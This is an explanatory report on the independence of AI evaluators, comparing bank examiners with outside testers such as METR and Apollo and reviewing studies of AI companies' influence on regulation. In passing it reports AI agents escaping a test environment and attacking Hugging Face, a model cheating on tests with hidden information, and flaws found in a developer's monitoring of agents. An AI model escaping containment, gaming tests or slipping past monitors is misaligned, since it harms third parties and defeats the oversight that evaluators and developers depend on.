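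Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI evaluation with bond ratings before the 2008 crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool. Some evidence supports her comparison. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia on companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

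Other evaluators raise money from investors. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on tasks from particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year. Investors' money can free an evaluator from relying on developers' fees for a while, but investors will eventually expect a return, and AI developers are obvious customers.

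METR, a nonprofit, is funded mainly by donations. CNBC reports that in August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. Its contributions for all of 2024 were $13.6 million, although pledges and money received are not strictly comparable. METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from frontier developers' employees or at their direction. A small part of its income comes from a contract to provide technical help to the European AI Office.

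The distinction became important after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI enlisted two METR employees and a contractor to review the incident. METR said it accepted no payment from OpenAI for this work, but OpenAI still decided whom to invite, so refusing payment removed only part of METR's dependence on the company.

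METR also relies on developers for access and free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. Its *Featured Research* page names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as companies that have supplied both. METR needs this help to test unreleased models, and a developer could withdraw it. Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they were worried about trade secrets, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

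Despite this dependence, METR has published findings that embarrassed developers. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* mentions that METR found an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult tests by using hidden information. This counts against the idea that METR simply protects the companies, but outsiders cannot know what an evaluator chose to leave out.

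Donors can have interests too. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the members of the AI EvaluatorForum, a group of twelve research organisations, have close ties to the AI industry through their funders and staff. For example, the chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Many members also grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, notes that these links have also drawn political criticism.

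The Forum has written its own standard for independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman objects that the standard lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies and does not cover an evaluator's past consulting or pending job offers. He adds that it cannot stop a developer from using the promise of future access to influence a current evaluation. METR refuses money from developers' staff, but this would not necessarily exclude a donor who owned shares in a developer. None of this proves that an evaluator has changed a result, and some donors may want harsh findings, for example because they believe AI is very dangerous.

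METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Such experience helps an evaluator understand what developers do, but it could also lead to the shared outlook that Kwak called cultural capture, even if payments were banned.

### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a more permanent arrangement on 14 July 2026, a standards body based on FINRA that would test the most capable AI models. Developers would at first share a model with the body up to 30 days before release. Once the process had been shown to work, a model might have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis wrote that the body would need substantial funding, probably mostly from industry.

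Tech Trenches objects that firms which pay for a regulator gain a say in how much it can obstruct them. It also criticises Hassabis for letting developers help design the first tests. His proposed body would only "eventually" build its own tests, unseen by developers, and he gave no date. Hassabis proposed that the body be controlled by a board of independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, with no seats for developers' executives.

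Whoever sits on its board, the body would still depend on the developers' money, which would be a more serious problem if they could reduce or withhold it. If contributions were voluntary, a developer could threaten to stop paying after a bad result. A law that fixed each developer's contribution and let none of them choose their regulator would give the body some of the protection that auditors had under Gujarat's new system. Even then, the body might be weaker than FINRA, which collects from thousands of firms, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and a single one could account for a large part of the budget.

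Tech Trenches would fund the body from taxes instead. This would take direct influence over its income away from developers but give it to elected politicians, who can also favour the industry. The banking agencies avoid that political influence because they fund themselves. An AI supervisor would need some protection from both developers and politicians, such as a compulsory levy at a rate fixed for several years.

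### Paying private regulators to find problems

Another idea is to license several private regulators and make them compete. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed such a "regulatory market" for AI in 2019. The government would set safety targets, and each AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator to show that it met the targets. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modeled how the government should pay these regulators.

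In the model, a regulator first decides whether to invest in good staff and tools. Investing costs it 1 unit of profit. In the main example, a regulator that invests has a 60 per cent chance of catching an unsafe company, and one that does not invest has none. Two companies are racing to bring an AI system to market. They see which kind of regulator they face before deciding whether to take safety precautions. A company that skips precautions moves faster but risks a disaster, and if the regulator catches it, it must slow to half the speed of a safe company.

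Bova and colleagues focus on what they call the dilemma zone, where society would be better off if companies were careful but competition pushes them to take risks. A capable regulator can change this, because companies in this zone learn to take precautions when the regulator has invested and to skip them otherwise.

The government might offer a bounty, paying the regulator only for each unsafe company it catches, so that the public pays only for results. But if the regulator invests in becoming capable, it deters companies from being unsafe, finds nothing to report, and cannot recover its investment. It does better by not investing, and the companies go back to skipping precautions.

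Bova and colleagues instead propose a "vigilant incentive", which would pay every regulator in advance and take the money back if the government later discovered that the regulator had missed an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 units, the regulator's profits are as follows.

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty: invests / does not invest | Vigilant: invests / does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the regulator invests | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 |
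| Always unsafe | −0.28 / 0 | −0.57 / 0 |
| Always safe | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 1.2 |

The first row describes the dilemma zone, where a regulator that invests loses 1 under the bounty but gains 0.2 under the vigilant incentive, because the latter lets it keep the payment when companies behave well. A larger bounty would not solve the problem. Above about 1.67 units, it would make investing profitable while companies were always unsafe, but the profit would disappear as soon as the companies adapted.

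The vigilant payment, g, must be large enough to satisfy

g > c ÷ (1 − p²)

Here c is the extra cost of investing and p is the chance that a regulator that hasn't invested catches an unsafe company. The model squares p because the regulator keeps its payment only if it catches both companies. In the example, c is 1 and p is 0, so any payment above 1 is enough. If a regulator could catch half of unsafe companies without investing, the payment would have to exceed 1.33.

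The vigilant incentive still has a weakness, shown in the last row of the table. If companies become safe whatever the regulator does, a regulator earns more by not paying for good staff and tools. Standards then slip until some companies start taking risks again. Regulators in the simulations therefore did not always invest.

Bova and colleagues also compared this market with a government regulator that always invests. The government regulator deterred all unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, but it also punished companies for taking risks that society would have preferred to allow. Private regulators did this less because they stopped investing when they could not deter companies. The private regulators' advantage depends heavily on the assumption that a government regulator would never adjust its effort.

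The simulations use 50 companies and 50 regulators that copy their more successful peers, but only a few companies develop frontier AI. The model also matches companies with regulators, whereas companies in a real regulatory market would choose their own. It therefore leaves out the shopping for lenient auditors that corrupted audits in Gujarat. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to regulators likely to judge them favourably, and they name collusion and capture as problems for future work.

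Vigilant incentives also require the government to discover violations that a private regulator missed, so it would need its own experts and information. In Gujarat, an engineer could return to the same chimney and take the same reading, but AI evaluators have no measurement as dependable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative about other settings. If a model later behaved badly, the government would have to decide whether the evaluator had been careless or whether no available test would have caught the problem. A second evaluator could at least repeat the first one's tests if it had the same access. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have asked developers to give several evaluation groups access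 on equal terms.

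## Studies of AI companies' influence on regulation

Researchers have studied AI companies' influence on the officials who write their rules by interviewing policy experts, coding news reports, analysing public comments and examining the companies' arguments. Most of this work is about how rules are made, because governments had few AI rules to enforce at the time of the research.

### What policy experts reported

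Wei, Ezell and colleagues define regulatory capture in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. Failed lobbying is therefore not capture, and neither is a bad policy that industry did nothing to bring about. Unlike Carpenter and Moss's test, the definition does not require proof that industry intended the result.

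In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews, mostly with people based in the United States. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. These came up most often:

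| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings and host events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund researchers or give them scarce computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefit from deference to their expertise and prestige | 7 |
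| Media capture | Sponsor coverage and build ties with journalists | 7 |

As an example of agenda-setting, the former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, where officials are at the same disadvantage as someone disputing the military's own statistics. Other experts said that companies publish voluntary safety policies that then become the starting point for regulation. One expert thought that politicians adopt executives' views because they want to be near "the cool tech CEO", but nobody suggested that officials identify with the AI industry in the way Kwak thought financial regulators had identified with banks.

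Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, and rules that place duties on the businesses using a model instead of on its developer. Some feared lax enforcement. One recalled that technology companies had broken established rules for as long as ten years because enforcement officials did not understand what was happening. The interviewee's example was Facebook letting advertisers target housing adverts by race.

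Only three interviewees discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One argued that AI developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses worth protecting. That argument is now out of date, since critics cite OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue growth as evidence of a duopoly. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars.

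Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion. The sample was small and not random, and the interviewer supplied the list of channels. The counts therefore show which channels these experts considered important, but not how often companies used them or how well they worked.

### Counting influence in news reports

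In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. The mechanisms fall into five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over research and public debate.

Twenty-five of the study's 100 articles were a random sample from a collection that experts had assembled on regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. Two researchers read each article separately and recorded every mechanism they saw, with the passage that supported it. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and agreed on none for the remaining 35. They then discussed their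 differences and dropped any label they could not agree on, which left 249 instances.

The most common categories were influence over research and debate, and evasion of the law. The researchers found companies disregarding existing laws in 17 per cent of articles and interpreting them contentiously in 14 per cent. Nearly half the articles also contained an argument that served to justify capture. The most frequent was that regulation stifles innovation (16 per cent), followed by complaints about red tape (15 per cent).

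Many of the 249 instances would not be capture under Wei and colleagues' definition. A company can infringe copyright, for example, without influencing any official. Birhane and colleagues include such cases because they fear that repeated violations will make it normal for AI companies to operate beyond regulators' reach. That worry about enforcement is reasonable, but the total does not measure how many decisions industry changed. The University of Edinburgh announced in a press release, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, that AI companies influence regulation with techniques like those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, but the researchers write that their results cannot show any effect on regulatory outcomes.

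The results also depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3 per cent of the Reuters reports, and moves between government and industry appeared in 24 per cent and 5 per cent. Yet Wei and colleagues report that advocacy was identified as a major channel in 13 of their 17 interviews, and they cite a finding that industry hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. Private meetings seldom make the news, so a study of news reports will probably underrepresent them and overrepresent public statements and lawsuits.

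### What companies tell agencies in public

When an American agency proposes a rule, it normally has to invite public comments and consider them. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued that companies can gain control of this process through "information capture", by submitting so much technical material that no one else can match it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared different kinds of commenter, holding comment length equal.

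Businesses cited less evidence than every other group except individuals. Government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone produce information capture. Wei and colleagues' interviews are consistent with this, since only one expert mentioned companies overloading officials with information.

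Trade associations complicate the result because they speak for companies. They cited government sources 2.3 times as often as individual businesses did, and legal sources 3.3 times as often. Companies may be giving their opinions and leaving the legal case to their associations.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of technical information. A company can fill a comment with internal data and cite nothing. The researchers excluded reports attached to comments, where a company trying to overwhelm an agency might put its material. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39 per cent for universities.

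### Safety research as an argument against rules

Companies sometimes influence regulation through work that may be valuable in itself. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use protective technologies to reduce the burden of regulation. Sometimes companies use the technology to avoid an existing law. For example, a developer that trains a model on artificial data can argue that privacy law does not apply, because the data describe no real person. Companies can also use the technology to shape future law.

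Safety evaluations are Yew and Judge's main example of the latter. Several developers have promised to add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, and they present the tests as rigorous in those policies. When governments propose binding rules, however, the same companies emphasise how immature the science of testing is. Writing about California's safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge think such arguments direct governments towards funding research and endorsing voluntary standards.

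They do not claim that the tests are useless or that the companies are insincere. The two positions can also be consistent, because a test may be good enough to justify caution but too imprecise to support a legal penalty. The argument that the science is too immature for binding rules becomes an obstacle if its proponents never explain what would make the science mature enough.

The immaturity of AI tests is a better argument against detailed rules than against supervision. Nobody can directly measure a bank's probability of failure either, and Tarullo gives this as a reason to have examiners who use judgement. Even before there is an agreed method of measurement, an official with access to a developer's staff and documents could ask why the developer trusted a test.

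### Did the influence change any decisions?

The open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act shows how hard it is to establish that a company influenced a law. Yew and Judge report that Google asked for open-source software to be left out of an early draft, and the final law exempts it, except for high-risk and certain other uses. But lawmakers may have wanted to protect open-source developers anyway. To show that Google changed their decision, a researcher would need evidence of what lawmakers would have done without the request, perhaps from successive drafts and records of meetings.

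None of these studies makes such a comparison. Research on American rule-making in general comes closer, and Tran and colleagues summarise some of it. Yackee and others found that businesses' comments have disproportionate influence on final rules. In 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often rejected comments from well-resourced groups but discussed them anyway, apparently to protect the rule in court.

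Influence on supervisors is even harder to detect, because supervisors often act in private. Wei and colleagues' interviewees could only predict what it would look like. One expected companies to hire many more officials once an agency's interpretation of a single line of law could decide whether a company survived. Another said that AI auditors already attend the same events as the companies. Such contact could lead to leniency, but hiring officials might not, since studies of bank examiners found that states whose examiners often moved into finance were stricter.

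### Escaping regulation or keeping rivals out

Critics accuse AI companies of capture for opposite reasons. *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that government has let industry expertise lead its approach to AI. On its account, companies support oversight until it might bind them. They cooperated on voluntary testing, but large parts of the industry fought SB 1047, a bill that would have required basic documentation and review from the largest companies for a narrow class of advanced models.

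In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to "pace the frontier", and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was formerly the White House's AI and crypto czar (The Tribune, *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*), replied on 13 September that the two companies were the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. In the post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended so that they could form a cartel, and of wanting evaluators to police weaker competitors. He wrote that demanding their preferred rules as a condition of slowing down would look like blackmail. If they did not slow down on their own, he argued, their call would be "just another bid for regulatory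 capture" or an election-season ploy.

Sacks would rely on product liability, which lets people harmed by a product sue its maker, instead of an approval process. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that strict European liability rules take effect on 9 December. Sacks also thinks the danger is exaggerated, and told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Dickinson (2026) makes a more general case for existing law in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that rules written for a new technology tend to entrench the largest companies because those companies have the strongest reason to shape them.

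The commentator Erick Erickson explained in a column for Townhall how audits could favour large companies. An audit costs much the same whatever the company's size, whereas liability grows with what its product does. A $5 million audit, for instance, would take 0.05 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion and half the revenue of one earning $10 million.

Size thresholds are the usual way to spare start-ups the cost of regulation. A rule like SB 1047, which covered only the largest companies, would have cost a start-up nothing. Erickson fears that start-ups would not clear a threshold based on model size, but falling below one would normally exempt them. The burden would fall on companies that grew past the threshold and on large rivals. Erickson considers Meta the most exposed because it releases open models, but he also reports that it made over $60 billion in profit last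 year. Meta could easily afford an audit, although a rule that restricted open release could seriously harm it.

Wei and colleagues' interviewees also described lobbying to raise the thresholds in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. Such lobbying is more consistent with an industry trying to escape regulation than with one trying to impose it on small competitors.

If competitors are nowhere near the frontier and falling further behind, as Sacks says, OpenAI and Anthropic have little to gain by excluding them, which weakens his explanation of their motive. Erickson's account is more plausible on this point because he says open models are only about four months behind and catching up. The two leaders might still benefit from an agreement to slow each other down. Such an agreement could break antitrust law, which Amodei gives as a reason for the government to mediate.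 Erickson treats this request for mediation as evidence of a cartel, but a company that sincerely feared losing the race by slowing down alone would also need to make it.

In the passages Erickson quotes from his essay, Amodei asks Congress for transparency and third-party auditing, which is less than an approval process. Hassabis's plan might eventually require models to pass tests before release, which is closer to what Sacks opposes. Liability also leaves a gap that supervision could fill, because courts, like a passive supervisor, act after someone has been harmed, and a company cannot pay for damage greater than its assets.

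The opposite accusations can both be right. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. They would then avoid new costs, while competitors would have to catch up. Anthropic's warning against prescriptive law in 2024 and its call for compulsory audits in 2026 are consistent with this strategy, but also with the company becoming more worried as its models improved. Its motives would be clearer if it backed a rule that required expensive changes to its own practices.

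Accusations of capture can also serve private interests. Wei and colleagues cite Adler's research on Boston, where claims that regulators had been captured helped legitimise the deregulation of ride-hailing.

### Evaluators and Anthropic's investors

Sacks also wrote that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Some of METR's ties to Anthropic are public. METR relies on Anthropic for free access to its models, and Amodei named METR as the kind of group that should work inside developers. METR refuses money from developers and their staff, but not necessarily from the developers' outside investors.

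Erickson's column names two investors in Anthropic, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who also fund AI safety causes. He links Tallinn's giving to groups that publicised a former Anthropic researcher's warning about AI, and Moskovitz's foundation to a scholarship the researcher once held. The column gives no sources for these connections and puts Sacks's post on the wrong day. Erickson discloses that Anthropic's model Claude wrote nearly all of the column. Even if every connection is real, none is a payment to METR or a sign that METR altered a result.

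The rest of the accusation is an inference that investors fund safety groups to bring about regulation that will raise the value of their shares, and that evaluators go along with this. But people who fear AI might both donate to safety research and invest in the developer they consider most careful, which would create the same ties. Alarm about AI can also hurt Anthropic's shareholders. Erickson himself mentions a report that the company's filing for its planned share sale will list a backlash against AI as a risk.

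METR's harsh finding about an OpenAI model does not rebut Sacks's claim either, because criticism of OpenAI could help Anthropic. An evaluator with unrelated funders would provide better evidence by repeating METR's tests on Anthropic's models and publishing any differences.

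## What outsiders can see inside a bank and inside an AI developer

A bank examiner has a legal right to see almost everything in a bank, while outsiders who examine an American AI developer mostly see what the developer has agreed to show them. Even a determined examiner cannot find problems in withheld records, so access limits what any supervisory stance can achieve.

### Rights and invitations

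Federal law lets the examiner of a national bank look into all of the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The examiner decides which loan files to read, including files the bank would rather not show. A bank that changes its charter gets a different examiner, but it will have one for as long as it takes insured deposits. If a bank refuses access, supervisors can respond with orders and fines, and anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years.

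No American supervisor has a comparable right over AI developers, although the European Union has given its AI Office some powers of this kind. Investigators and courts can demand a developer's documents, but usually only once they have opened a case. Otherwise, outsiders depend on an agreement with the developer, which chooses the evaluator, negotiates which models and staff the evaluator will see, and can decline to renew. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes from this that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. That is true of an agreement between two private bodies, but a developer that withdrew access it had publicly promised would damage its reputation and perhaps prompt new legislation. Nobody knows how serious these consequences would be, because no large developer has yet removed an embedded evaluator.

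Restrictions on publication weaken an AI evaluator much more than they weaken a bank examiner, who can publish almost nothing but can order the bank to change. The evaluator cannot give orders, so its influence depends on what it can tell the public.

### What each level of access can establish

At the lowest level of access, which every customer has, an outsider sends questions or tasks to the public version of a model and records the answers. This can show that the model is able to do something dangerous, but a failure proves little, because the model may have refused a task it could have done, or the tester may have asked badly. Customers also can't test models the developer keeps to itself. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

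At the next level, the developer supplies a version without safeguards, meaning the filters and the training that make a model refuse harmful requests. The tester can then separate what the model can do from what the safeguards stop it doing, which matters because thieves or clever users may get round them. Some developers also share early checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. A checkpoint can reveal a problem in time to fix it, but the finished model may behave differently, so the tester needs to see both.

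Reasoning records and logs come third. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An examiner who reads it can sometimes see that a model recognised a test or looked for a way to cheat, which the final answer would not show. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models with their raw chains of thought. Logs of internal use go further because they record what a model did during real work rather than in a test. Their value depends on who selects them, since a developer could choose favourable transcripts, just as a bank could choose favourable loan files.

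None of this shows how the company reached its decisions. To learn that, an examiner needs access to internal documents and staff. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025, it received non-public evidence in the form of existing internal materials, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). Interviews can turn up things the examiner did not know to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

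Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what documents can add to model testing. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. The private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement gave readers less reason for concern than the private one, though it was not false, and testing the public model would not have revealed the difference.

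The last level is the model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training that make up the model. Someone who holds the weights can run any test without the developer watching, retrain the model to bring out abilities it does not normally show, and study its internal workings. Some developers publish their weights, so outsiders can do all this without permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement, and those of OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships.

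Deeper access to a model does not necessarily show how its developer operates. An examiner with DeepSeek's weights can learn a great deal about the model but nothing about how DeepSeek uses its unreleased models, who reads its monitoring alerts, or whether managers overruled a warning. A bank supervisor would focus an examination on such matters. Supervisors of AI developers probably need access to documents and staff more than to weights, though an examiner who suspects that a model is hiding an ability may need the weights to check.

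### Security and the developer's premises

Wider access creates more places to steal from. An evaluator that held a frontier model's weights, or notes on how the developer trained it, would be an attractive target and would normally have a much smaller security budget than the developer. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and used a substantial amount of its credits. In May, others probed METR's public systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

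Reuters reported in October that AI companies also feared evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals. Banks have less reason to fear this from examiners, partly because the law makes it a crime for an examiner to reveal borrowers' names without permission. A private evaluator's duty of confidentiality comes mainly from its contract.

Working on the developer's premises reduces both risks, because the material never leaves. METR and Redwood Research tried this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied both researchers on site and supplied their devices, which they could not take away. With this access, they found several vulnerabilities, previously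 unknown to OpenAI, in its monitoring of agents.

The arrangement also had drawbacks. A company that owns the examiner's laptop could see which files the examiner opens, and staff may speak less freely in front of an escort. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The publication terms let OpenAI redact the summary and barred the evaluators from disclosing the redactions independently. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A bank's supervisor would normally have someone check a correction before closing the matter.

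Long periods on site may also produce the shared outlook that Kwak described, but outsiders who work elsewhere can still be close to developers' staff. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

### Testing agreements with governments

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and announced more with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Its tests mostly concern national security, especially cyberattacks and biological weapons.

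OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, that it had worked with both governments' institutes and with private testers. It said it gave outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final release candidate. That is fairly deep access to one model. A government tester may also have classified knowledge of weapons or hacking that no private evaluator can match.

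Hatheway objects that CAISI's evaluations may be rigorous but not independent, since CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. The larger weakness is that an institute tests what the developer brings to it. It might well discover on its own that a model it has been given can help an attacker, but it would have no way to discover a model nobody has mentioned or an accident during training. It is like a bank supervisor who can study one loan thoroughly but doesn't have a list of the others.

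### What the September pledges became

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. He cited supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

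Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September and announced its main arrangement a month later. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, it would show the evidence to evaluators and let them report their conclusions. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to the announcement, as quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

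METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Withholding customer data protects privacy, but it also makes METR's access different from that of bank examiners, whose work centres on customers' loan files. Without that data, METR presumably cannot check for itself how customers have misused a model.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access for Anthropic's outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, is currently in this tier. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval. The third tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator in it. Anthropic cannot veto what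 METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations it calls embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will send six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will test four claims, including that training did not reward such behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment, which is whether models behave as intended. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz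 (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's part looks much like ordinary contract work.

Apollo's terms give it far weaker powers than a bank examiner has. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to its intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo may publish what an employee tells the team only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

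| | Bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Law | Agreement | Agreement |
| May see | Any of the bank's records | Internal systems, apart from three closed categories | Material relevant to four agreed claims |
| May question | Any officer, under oath if necessary | Staff, as a colleague would | Employees whom OpenAI approves |
| Duration | As long as the bank takes insured deposits | Pledged as ongoing | Four months |
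| May publish | Almost nothing except final orders | Its findings, with narrow redactions | Two reports, with redactions |
| Cost of refusal | Orders, fines, possible prosecution | A broken public promise | A broken public promise |

Von Arx complained that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the messaging system staff use to discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to meet more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with choosing credible partners without being forced to, but thinks the result falls well short of what Altman promised.

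The terms of access matter most for problems the evaluator doesn't already know about. At Anthropic, METR could plausibly come across one in an internal document or hear about it informally from a worried employee. At OpenAI, METR sets its own priorities within the training run it has been given and might find failures there that the company's monitors missed. But OpenAI chose the run, and METR probably wouldn't see a problem in another one.

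### Seeing the evidence without being able to show it

Before the embedding began, Anthropic gave METR deep access for an 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could see benchmark scores for unreleased models and interview researchers. It could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic allowed METR to disclose this and to describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

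METR concluded that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been blunter in May, judging that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak survey of staff.

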